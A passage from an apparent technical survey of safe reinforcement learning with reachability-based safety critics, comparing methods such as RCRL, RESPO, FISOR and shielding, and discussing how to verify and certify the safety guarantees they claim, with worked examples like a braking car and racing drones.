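| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety backup | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The safety backup toppled blocks in 10 runs and SQRL, at the looser limit, in 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. There is stronger evidence for the backup in the result that halving SQRL's risk limit reduced accidents by only three and left most tasks unfinished. The paper reports results at two thresholds for SQRL but only one for the safety backup. Running both filters over a range of thresholds and comparing their completion rates at equal numbers of accidents would settle whether the backup itself accounts for the advantage.

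## Using the critic as a constraint while learning a task

A controller that always takes the action with the highest safety value ignores its task. At the level crossing, it brakes fully whenever the car is moving, because gentler braking lowers the safety value. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the safest action is necessary only at the boundary of the safe set. Further inside, several actions are safe, and the controller can choose among them by reward. One option is to train a separate task policy and override it at runtime. Several methods instead train a single policy on the task reward, with the safety critic as a constraint.

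### A limit on the average or at every state

The usual formulation is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step in the failure set has a cost, often 1, and the policy must maximise its expected total discounted reward while keeping its expected total discounted cost below a limit η. Both expectations are taken over starting states as well as random events.

Such a limit can permit frequent crashes. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1. A policy meets the limit if it never crashes from nine starting positions and always crashes from the tenth. Even a policy that crashes in every run meets the limit if each crash comes after 230 steps, because 0.99^230 is just under 0.1.

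Yu and colleagues replace the limit with a condition at every state. Let V^π(s) be the lowest safety margin that policy π meets from state s, and J^π(s) its expected total reward. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) requires V^π(s) ≥ 0 at every starting state in the safe set and maximises the average of J^π over those states. No policy can meet the condition from a state outside the safe set, so there the policy maximises V^π, which keeps the worst violation as small as possible.

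Setting η to zero would, in principle, rule out the same failures. But a total cost is never negative, so it would have to be exactly zero, and Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that a network with small errors can hardly output that value. A safety value can be positive or negative, so its threshold lies inside its range.

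### A multiplier for every state

Gradient methods can enforce a constraint by putting a price on violating it, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The price rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls towards zero while the policy meets it with room to spare. A limit on an average needs only one multiplier. RCRL has a condition at every state, so it trains a network λ(s) and solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ J^π(s) + λ(s) V^π(s) ],

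where the expectation is over starting states. This avoids having to know the safe set in advance. In a doomed state V^π stays negative, so λ(s) climbs to a preset maximum and the safety term outweighs the reward. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches that of the original problem as this maximum goes to infinity, provided both problems have only one solution.

The safety critic learns from the 2019 backup, but with the policy's next action instead of the best one. The critics update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. If these speeds differ enough, the critics become accurate for the current policy before it changes much, and the policy adapts to the current multiplier before the multiplier changes much.

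Yu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, smooth function approximators, a policy that meets every constraint, and learning rates whose ratios go to zero. It also treats the discounted fixed point as the true safety value, so the result implies safety only for γ close enough to 1. In practice, the learning rates stay much closer together than the proof assumes. In a quadrotor experiment, the policy's learning rate began at a fifth of the critic's and ended equal to it, but the policy was updated only every fourth step.

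That experiment used a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a vertical circle while staying within a band of heights that excluded the circle's top and bottom. Over five training runs, RCRL learned to stay within the band and tracked the circle almost as well as the band allowed. Versions with a limit on total cost or a fixed penalty earned more reward but violated the band. A version constrained by a barrier function stayed safe by flying horizontally. RCRL's zero violations were observed in tests from four fixed starting positions, and the quadrotor could have stayed safe from all four by hovering.

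In Safety Gym, where simulated robots with up to 112 sensor readings drive around obstacles, RCRL had lower violation rates than four other versions of PPO. It had more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set.

### The safe set of the current policy

RCRL's critic evaluates the policy being trained. The states it marks as safe form a *policy-specific safe set*, which lies inside the largest safe set and is generally smaller. For example, if the current policy at the crossing brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/8 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the line, its value is therefore 30 − 50 = −20, although full braking would stop it with 5 metres to spare. After one second of full braking, the car would be 14 metres from the line at 12 metres per second. The critic still gives that action a value of 14 − 18 =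 −4, because the value is based on the current policy's gentler braking from then on.

Full braking still has the higher value, so training can improve the policy step by step. The negative sign does not prove that failure is unavoidable from this state. A method that ignores the reward wherever the current critic is negative may rule out states that a better policy could use. A rule that rejects all actions with negative values would leave this car with no allowed action.

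The policy's safe set also changes during training. It grows when the policy learns to brake harder and shrinks when the policy learns to brake later for more reward, so old labels can mark safe states as unsafe or unsafe states as safe. In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues describe a shift in the literature from the safe set of one policy to the largest safe set.

Any policy that meets all of RCRL's constraints has the largest safe set, if the starting states cover that set. This follows from the constraints, but it does not show that training finds such a policy. On a double integrator, the learned set closely matched a grid solution. The larger tests had no exact set for comparison.

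### RESPO: estimating the probability of a violation

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduces RESPO, which was designed to fix two weaknesses of RCRL. RCRL assumes deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, and it gives little guidance once the agent has violated a constraint. For example, a robot 5 centimetres inside a forbidden zone has a safety value of −5 whether it leaves at once or stays at that depth forever. Its total cost is lower if it leaves, so RESPO minimises total cost in states where a violation is unavoidable.

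To tell which states are doomed, RESPO learns an estimate p(s) of the probability of entering the failure set, using the same backup as Srinivasan and colleagues. With C^π(s) for the expected total cost, the objective is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ (1 − p(s)) (J^π(s) − λ C^π(s)) − p(s) C^π(s) ].

Where p is 0, the policy maximises reward under a cost limit of zero. Where p is 1, only the cost matters.

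Since p also describes the current policy, RESPO could have the same problem. The learning speeds are meant to prevent this, with the critics fastest, then the policy, then p, and the multiplier slowest. If p wrongly marks a state as doomed, the policy ignores the reward there and minimises cost, so it learns to stay safe and p falls. The convergence proof again covers finite problems and local optima. According to the appendix of *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, p approaches the estimate for a safest policy only as the multiplier goes to infinity.

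Ganai and colleagues tested the order of the learning speeds by making p learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower in two Safety Gym tasks. Every change lowered the reward. They explain that a fast p converges to the current policy's chance of failure, while a slow p may leave time for the multiplier to become very large.

RESPO also guarantees recovery when the dynamics are deterministic and γ is close enough to 1. If some policy can bring the system back to a state from which it then stays safe, the optimal policy does so too. The required γ can be high. For example, say returning takes ten steps with a cost of 1 each, while staying away incurs a cost of 1 every hundredth step forever. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is about 9.6 for returning and 0.6 for staying away, so the optimal policy never returns. Returning has the lower cost only when γ exceeds about 0.999.

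The main experiments covered six environments from Safety Gym, PyBullet and MuJoCo. The baselines were plain PPO, four methods that limit total cost (PPO-Lagrangian, CRPO, P3O and PCPO), and three with stricter constraints (RCRL, a barrier function, and FAC, which also uses a multiplier network). Ganai and colleagues report that RESPO generally had the highest reward of the safety methods while keeping cost low, with no violations in HalfCheetah. In PointButton, RCRL had slightly higher reward but over three times as many violations.

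Two variants help explain the result. PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward, which supports Zheng and colleagues' objection. But when Ganai and colleagues replaced total cost with the safety value in RESPO, violations rose sharply. They argue that the safety value gives a weak training signal because it improves only when the worst moment does.

### FISOR: learning the safe set from recordings

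Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, uses only recorded data and learns the safe set before the policy. It trains the safety critic with the 2019 backup and expectile regression, which Jiang and colleagues later used for emergency swerves. The critic estimates what the safest recorded actions could achieve, so it does not change as the new policy learns. Like Jiang and colleagues' critic, it can miss safe actions that are rare in the data.

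FISOR then trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into actions, to imitate the recorded actions, each with a new weight. In states labelled safe, actions with negative safety values get no weight, and high-reward actions among the rest get more. In all other states, safer actions get more weight. Because the reward critic, the safety critic and the policy each have their own fixed training target, errors cannot pass back and forth between them.

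With exact, undiscounted values, choosing only actions with a safety value of zero or more keeps the system safe forever. This no longer follows with a discount, because an action can have a value of zero even though the next state's value is negative. If the margin is 1 and γ is 0.99, for example, the next state's value can be −0.01. On DSRL, a benchmark for safe learning from recorded data, Zheng and colleagues report that FISOR was the only method to meet the safety requirement in every task, with the highest returns in most. They call this a guarantee in the abstract, although it is a test result.

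### One backup for reward and safety

FISOR's reward critic ignores the constraint, so it can prefer an action because of later rewards that only an unsafe policy could collect. Rao, Jayanth, Eysenbach and Fisac (October 2026) address this in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* by combining reward and safety in a single backup. The full version includes an adversary. Without it, and with rewards that are never negative, the joint value satisfies

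Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), K g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], K Y(s, a) }.

Y(s, a) is the discounted safety value of taking action a and then following the policy that maximises Q. The constant K scales the margins to the size of the rewards. When K g and K Y are large, neither minimum matters, and the right-hand side becomes r + γ E[max Q], the ordinary backup for a sum of rewards. When Y is negative and K is large enough, Q is also negative. Safe actions keep Q values of zero or more, so the action with the highest Q is safe whenever a safe action exists.

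The backup for Q is a contraction if Y is fixed, and the backup for Y is a contraction if the policy is fixed, both for the same reason as the earlier backups. The combined backup may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can change the best action. Suppose braking and coasting have almost equal Q-values when the car is 30 metres from the line at 20 metres per second. If the policy switches from braking to coasting for the next second, the state's safety value can drop from 5 to −15, and the backup for Q multiplies this change by K.

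Rao and colleagues therefore let Y learn fast and Q slowly, with the ratio of their learning rates going to zero. When two actions tie, Y may have no single limit, so the proof follows a whole set of possible safety values. For finite tables, they prove that Q converges to values whose policies never leave the largest safe set and earn the highest return possible within it. This is a proof of zero violations, but it needs strong assumptions:

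- Q comes close to a table that already has the right sign for every action in the safe set.
- Every action that can leave the safe set has a clearly negative Y. This rules out discounts that are too low and, with random dynamics, failures too rare to make the average negative.
- Sampled targets are correct on average, which the minimum can prevent when the dynamics are random.
- Safety values within the safe set stay above some δ > 0, and K is at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ), where R is the largest possible reward.

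At γ = 0.99, the last condition requires K to be at least 101R/δ. A car that can only just stop at the line has a safety value of zero, so no finite K is enough if the table includes that state. For such cases, Rao and colleagues show that the lost reward is at most the amount given up by keeping a small extra margin, which shrinks as K grows. The guarantee applies to the learned policy and does not make exploration safe.

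An exact calculation, using a table of 60,379 states and nine actions, shows how much K matters. A point on a line had to stay within 1 of the origin, while the reward drew it towards 1.2. The *mask* below allows only safe actions and ranks them with a reward critic that ignores safety. The filter overrides the task policy only when the policy chooses an unsafe action.

| Method | Average return lost, compared with the best safe policy | Largest loss |
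|---|---|---|
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |
| Mask | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |

None of the policies violated the constraint. The joint value was best only at the largest K, and at K = 10,000 it already did worse than the much simpler mask.

### Violations in the neural version

JointSAC replaces the lookup tables with neural networks and trains them against an adversary, as ISAACS does. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated tasks with adversarial pushes. Eight of the tasks also had a speed limit. They trained five seeds per task and tested each one 300 times. The table gives the average return per run and, after the slash, the average cost, which is the number of steps in violation. The three methods on the right limit total cost, with the limit set to zero for the two Lagrangian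 methods.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,374 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | −1,510 / 0.04 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 453 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
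| Walker2d, speed limit (v0) | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 640 / 0.22 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |

JointSAC's average cost rounded to 0.00 in seven of the eleven tasks and was at most 0.03 in the others. The safety filter also reached 0.00 in seven tasks, so JointSAC's advantage over it is clearer in reward, which was higher in ten tasks.

An average of 0.03 over 1,500 runs is about 45 steps in violation, and an average that rounds to 0.00 could still include up to seven. The spread between seeds suggests that one seed caused most of the violations on Hopper. One seed also accounts for nearly all of PPO-Lagrangian's 152.87 on HalfCheetah, so that figure reflects one failed training run more than the method's usual behaviour.

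These results are empirical, because the networks do not meet the conditions of the proof. The joint critic learned at half the safety critic's rate throughout, and K was between 200 and 1,200. Raising K generally increased the reward, but on Walker2d high values made training unstable. Rao and colleagues chose the largest K for each task that caused neither violations nor instability. They also limited how strong the pushes were, because stronger pushes led to many violations with every method, including JointSAC.

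## Judging what a trained critic guarantees

An error rate covers only the states and disturbances that were tested. To guarantee that a controller avoids failure, a designer needs an argument that connects the convergence theorem for Q-learning to the real machine. The argument has five claims, and each can be false even if the ones above it are true. The table gives an example of each for the car at the level crossing, which needs v²/16 metres to stop.

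| Claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The table of Q-values converges to the discounted value. | The table rounds the state. A car 24.6 metres from the line at 20.4 metres per second counts as 25 metres and 20 metres per second, which is just safe, but it needs 26.0 metres to stop. |
| The discount is close enough to 1 for the sign to be right. | With γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a car 20 metres from the line at 20 metres per second has a value of +8.3, although it will overshoot by 5 metres. |
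| The network is close to the discounted value. | An error of 1 metre gives a positive value to a car that will overshoot by half a metre. |
| The simulator matches the machine. | The real brakes manage 7.5 metres per second squared instead of 8, so the car needs 26.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second instead of 25. |
| The disturbances stay within the modelled bound. | The design allows for a wet road, but the road is icy. |

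The convergence theorems cover at most the first two claims. Hsu and colleagues prove that their Q-learning converges on a finite grid of states and actions, and note that the deep version lacks this guarantee. More training can reduce the network's error, but it doesn't correct a low discount factor, a wrong brake model or a disturbance bound that leaves out ice.

### Why a small training error does not settle the sign

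Training reduces the difference between the critic W and its own backup. The difference that remains at a state is the *Bellman residual*. W differs from the exact discounted value by at most the largest residual divided by 1 − γ, according to the contraction bound that Akametalu and colleagues use to compare starting guesses. With γ = 0.999, a residual of 0.01 at every state allows an error of up to 10. If all margins lie between −1 and 1, this bound is too loose to help determine the sign of the exact value.

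Errors this large can occur. For a car parked 40 metres before the line, an estimate that is 10 metres too low has a residual of only 0.01. This error leaves the label unchanged, but overestimates can be worse. Suppose a system's margin is 1 until it fails and −1 from then on, and every estimate before the failure is 0.01 above its backup. These small errors add up along the path, so k steps before the failure the critic's value is

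W = 1 − 2γ^k + 10(1 − γ^k).

The exact discounted value is negative within 692 steps of the failure, while W is negative only within 86 steps. The mean squared residual, which a training curve typically shows, is at most 0.0001.

The bound also depends on the largest residual over all states, whereas training measures an average over a batch. In their work on certifiable reachability, Li and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning often settles on a suboptimal solution with a critic loss near zero.

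For networks trained directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on the residual over the whole region of interest and uses it to compute inner and outer approximations of the reachable set. A similar proof for a discounted critic would have to divide the residual bound by 1 − γ, and it would bound only the discounted value, whose sign may still be wrong. Without a discount, errors of at most ε per step add up to at most kε over k steps.

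### A test that guarantees safety forever

A more useful test doesn't depend on how close W is to any exact solution. For every state with W(s) ≥ 0, it requires

W(s) ≤ min{ g(s), max over actions of W(s′) }.

If this holds, some controller keeps the system safe forever from every state with W(s) ≥ 0. The proof is short:

1. Start in a state s₀ with W(s₀) ≥ 0. The test gives g(s₀) ≥ W(s₀) ≥ 0, so s₀ is outside the failure set.
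2. Take the action with the highest next value. It leads to a state s₁ with W(s₁) ≥ W(s₀) ≥ 0.
3. The test therefore applies to s₁ as well, and the argument repeats at every later step.

Every margin along this run is at least W(s₀), so W(s₀) is a lower bound on the true safety value. The proof assumes that the dynamics are exact and that some action attains the maximum. Replacing W(s′) with its minimum over all disturbances within a bound extends the proof to those disturbances.

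If only the sign matters, it is enough that g(s) ≥ 0 and that some action leads to a state with W(s′) ≥ 0. In continuous time, the check can be limited to the boundary, because the system can't jump across it. Wang and colleagues assume that W is smooth with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, and require ∇W · f ≥ 0 for some control at every boundary point. In discrete time, the check has to cover the whole set, because a single step can take the system from deep inside the set to outside it.

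Even the exact discounted value can fail this test. If V(s) = 0 and g(s) is positive, the 2019 equation forces the best next state to have the value

−(1 − γ) g(s) / γ.

This is the small drop below zero mentioned earlier for FISOR. The system leaves the set labelled safe after one step, no matter what the controller does.

Raising the threshold does not help. Whenever V(s) is below g(s), the equation gives

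max over actions of V(s′) = V(s) − (1 − γ)(g(s) − V(s)) / γ,

so even the best next value is lower than V(s). The braking car's values at γ = 0.9 fall in this way, from 8.39 to 5.99, 5.1 and 5. A state whose value equals the threshold and lies below its margin therefore drops below the threshold at the next step.

A safe state can fail the test. The braking car fails it at the start, although it can stop with 5 metres to spare. If the time to the worst moment has a known limit, Akametalu and colleagues' stricter threshold can still exclude every unsafe state. But the car may have to leave the selected set before it stops, so a filter that requires it to stay inside may leave it with no allowed action.

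### Checking the test on a network

A computer can't check the test at infinitely many states, so Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) search for a counterexample instead in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*. Their version of the test requires that wherever the critic Q(s, a) ≥ 0, the margin g(s) is at least 0 and some action a′ in the next state s′ satisfies Q(s′, a′) ≥ 0.

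The network consists of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. One yes-or-no variable per unit records which case applies, and the rest of the network becomes equations for an optimisation solver. If the solver proves that no state and action violate the conditions, the test holds throughout the region. A second network proposes the action a′, which is sound because one action with Q(s′, a′) ≥ 0 is enough.

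When the solver finds a counterexample, training continues on it. This can shrink the safe set until it is empty, as happened with an ordinary network in all four tasks. The proposed network processes the state in one branch and both the state and action in another, then multiplies the outputs. This structure matches how a control input affects the value over a short time step.

| Task | Ordinary network, verified set size | Multiplicative network, before verification | Multiplicative network, verified |
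|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Double integrator in two dimensions | 0 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The networks were small, with three to six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units in each branch. Even so, the 128 hidden units allow 2^128 on-off patterns, although the solver can rule out most of them in groups. The filter runs without a model, but the proof requires one so that the solver can compute where each action leads. The proof also assumes that there are no disturbances. It applies to one fixed set of weights, so the network must be verified again after any further training.

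### Rollouts as a practical repair

Rollouts of a fixed policy provide a function that passes the test by construction. Let W(s) be the lowest margin over the policy's entire run from s. Then W(s) = min{ g(s), W(s′) }, where s′ is the policy's next state. This can't exceed min{ g(s), max W(s′) }, where the maximum is over all available actions, because the policy's action is one of them. W has no discount or fitting error, even if the policy came from a poor critic.

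Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and simulate its actions to check whether they work. This check is why their two simple cars had no false successes once the labels came from simulated runs. If the policy is poor, the labels are more conservative than necessary but still correct for that policy.

*Shielding* extends the method to any task policy. Like the gameplay filter for walking robots, the shield simulates taking the proposed action and then following the learned safety policy. It allows the action only if the simulated run succeeds. Otherwise, the safety policy acts.

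If the system starts in a state from which the safety policy succeeds, the shield always has a working plan, because an accepted action leads to another such state and a rejected one leaves the current plan in place.

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the line, travelling at 20 metres per second, and the task policy selects braking at 4 metres per second squared for one second. That would leave the car 12 metres from the line at 16 metres per second, and it would then need 16 metres to stop, so the shield brakes fully instead. If the task policy selects 6 metres per second squared, the car would be 13 metres from the line at 14 metres per second after one second. Full braking would then stop it 0.75 metres before the line, so the shield allows the action.

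This depends on an accurate simulator. If the brakes can only reach 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.07 metres to stop and crosses the line. Even with these brakes, full braking from the start would have stopped it 3.3 metres before the line. A shield that requires a simulated margin of at least 1 metre would have rejected the action. Hsu and colleagues therefore require a simulator that is accurate or has a useful error bound.

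The rollout also has to end in a state that a known controller can hold forever, such as a parked car or the walking robots' stable stance. If it ends at a goal instead, safety is guaranteed only until the system reaches that goal. The shield also doesn't force the system to reach the goal. A task policy that drives in circles can pass every check as long as the goal stays reachable, so the designer may need to add a deadline.

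### Certifying a neighbourhood of states

A robot knows its own state only approximately, but a rollout starts from one exact state. Li and colleagues extend the check to all states within a distance ε of the measured one, and to all disturbances up to a size ε_d. Their first method uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly two runs can drift apart:

1. Simulate the learned policy for T steps without a disturbance, and record the states and controls.
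2. Apply the same controls from any other start in the neighbourhood. After t steps, the two runs are at most Δ_t = L^t ε + (1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) L_d ε_d apart. L and L_d are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics in the state and the disturbance.
3. Reduce each recorded margin by Δ_t times that margin's own Lipschitz constant.
4. Look for a step at which the reduced target margin is positive and every reduced safety margin up to then is positive too. If there is one, every state in the neighbourhood can reach the goal safely.

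This proof does not use the critic, and a bad policy only makes certification fail more often. But the bound grows quickly. With L = 1.1, an initial uncertainty becomes 17 times as large in 30 steps, and the disturbance term reaches 164 times its one-step size. The controls stay fixed, so no feedback brings the runs back together.

The second method uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation that can limit the lengths of vectors. It encloses the possible states using linear bounds on the dynamics, then searches for the lowest target and safety margins at each step. It takes longer than the first method but can certify more states, especially when it can represent the goal and obstacles exactly. Both methods ran in real time, at 10 checks per second, in two tests. The first had 12 state variables in total, and a small racing drone had to overtake another on the way to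 a gate. The second had 10 state variables, and a simulated car with nonlinear dynamics had to overtake another car on a highway while avoiding oncoming traffic.

| Share of runs that reached the goal safely under random disturbances | Drone racing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the learned reach-avoid set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Starts from the set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

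The first row shows why certification is worthwhile. In the drone task, 11% of runs failed although the critic had predicted success, and those runs used random disturbances, which are easier to handle than worst-case ones. The second row is consistent with the proof but adds little to it, because the disturbances there were also random.

Certifying a large region in advance is much harder than checking the current state. The tests used neighbourhoods of radius 0.1. A regular grid of these neighbourhoods needs 18 per axis to cover a 12-dimensional box with sides of length 1, or about 10¹⁵ in total. For systems of this size, the methods are therefore mainly useful for online checks and small regions.

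### Bounds on every cell of a grid

For small systems, it is possible to prove bounds on the value over the whole state space. In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) divide the state space into cells and compute a lower and an upper bound on the value in each. They use Li and colleagues' reach-avoid value, which, when computed exactly, has the correct sign at every discount factor.

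For each cell and control, a Lipschitz constant gives a box that contains every possible next state. The lower bound assumes that the system moves to the worst cell touching this box, and the upper bound assumes the best. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the cell can reach the goal safely. If the upper bound is zero or less, no state in the cell can, provided the computation includes all available controls. The algorithm splits the remaining cells in two and repeats the calculation.

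With suitable starting guesses, the lower bounds only rise and the upper bounds only fall, so the bounds are valid whenever the computation stops. A positive lower bound also limits the arrival time, because a run that takes t steps to reach the target has a value of at most γ^t times the highest target margin. With γ = 0.96 and a highest target margin of 0.5, a lower bound of 0.1 guarantees that the run reaches the target within 39 steps.

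A pure safety task requires γ = 1, because the sign-preserving discount gives every safe state the value 0, so no valid lower bound could be positive. With γ = 1, the lower bounds start at the lowest margin in each cell and fall, so they are valid only once they stop changing, which happens after finitely many sweeps.

The error formula is another general bound weakened by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). For cells of radius ε and margins with Lipschitz constant L, both bounds are within 2Lε/(1 − γ) of the true discounted value if, among other conditions, γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1. With ε = 0.026, L = √2 and γ = 0.96, the formula gives about 1.8, although the target margin in the paper's car example never exceeds 0.5. The bounds computed for that car were much more informative. On a grid of 120 cells per axis, they determined the label of about 83% of cells in under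 three seconds.

The table gives results with refinement on a laptop with 18 GB of memory.

| System | State variables | Share of the state space with a proven label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evasion | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Planar double integrator | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Kinematic bicycle | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

For the bicycle, the computation ran out of memory in the ninth round of refinement, and the table gives the result after eight. The method therefore has roughly the same size limit as other grid methods, but unlike an ordinary solver, it accounts for the error the grid introduces. This makes it a good reference for measuring a critic's false successes on systems with up to four state variables.

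The proofs apply to a system that moves in discrete steps, so they don't rule out a collision between steps. In most of these tests a step lasted 0.3 seconds, long enough for a car to clip an obstacle between two safe samples. Enlarging the obstacle by an upper bound on how far the car can move between samples would prevent this. A proof about the continuous motion would have to include the errors from numerical integration, and Tabbara and colleagues also note that a validated solver can bound them.

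### Guarantees from random samples

Sampling works in any number of dimensions, but it only limits how common failures are. Suppose a designer picks a threshold, draws N random states with critic values above it, and runs the policy from each. If more than a share ε of these states led to failure, the chance of seeing no failure would be less than (1 − ε)^N. To claim a failure rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − β, the designer therefore needs N runs without a failure, where

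N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, the designer needs 688 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the total to 920 runs, and the designer has to decide in advance to allow it. Trying ten thresholds and keeping any that passes increases the probability that one passes by chance. Dividing β by ten corrects for this and raises the requirement to 917 runs without a failure for each threshold.

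*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) chooses the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses errors on sampled data to bound errors on new data. The user sets ε and β, and the method returns a threshold δ. With confidence at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states with learned values above δ are unsafe.

These statements hold only for the distribution that supplied the samples. Suppose 1% of evenly sampled states fail, all in a thin layer along the boundary, and the layer makes up 2% of the set. Half the states in the layer then fail, so a last-moment filter, which keeps returning to the boundary, could fail far more often than 1% of the time. If no region is more than K times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most Kε. For the layer, K can be as high as 50, because all the states met in use could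 lie in that 2% of the set. The bound does not cover an opponent who looks for the failing states, because no distribution limits which states the opponent picks.

A better test samples whole missions, with the task policy, the filter and realistic disturbances all running. Its result then applies to missions, which are what most users care about. A new task policy changes which states the system visits, so it requires a new test.

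### What a safety claim has to state

Li and colleagues report that in hardware tests from 50 starting states in the certified set, their drone overtook the other drone every time. Together with the proof, this is one of the stronger claims for a learned reachability method, so it is a useful example for a checklist.

| A safety claim has to state | The drone-racing claim |
|---|---|
| Which starting states it covers | States within 0.1 of a certified centre; 50 starts on hardware |
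| What counts as success and failure | Being ahead of the other drone, faster than it and lined up with the gate, without hitting the gate's edge or entering the other drone's airflow |
| How long it holds | Up to the moment of overtaking, at most 15 steps ahead |
| Which controller it covers | The proof covers a recorded sequence of controls; the experiments used the learned policy |
| Which model it assumes | Each drone accelerates as commanded along three axes, and the other flies to the gate under a known controller |
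| Which disturbances it allows | Unpredicted acceleration of the other drone of up to 0.1 metres per second squared |
| What kind of evidence supports it | A proof for the model; 50 successes on hardware |
| Which runs it leaves out | A few crashes due to low battery charge or failures of the motion-capture system |

The fourth row matters because the learned policy, unlike the recorded controls, reacts to disturbances. The proof shows that a safe sequence of controls exists, but not that the policy finds one under every allowed disturbance. Flying the recorded controls would match the proof exactly, while keeping the policy would require a different proof that accounts for how it reacts.

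The model also leaves out the time a drone needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The hardware flights are the only evidence that this delay is small enough to ignore. Fifty successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 5.8% on the real drone.

Leaving out the crashes is reasonable in a test of the theorem, which assumes working sensors and motors. But someone who wants to fly the drone near people needs a crash rate that includes them. Li and colleagues do not say how many there were. If there were three, the drone would have crashed in 3 of 53 flights, or about 6%, and a better critic would not have prevented any of those crashes.
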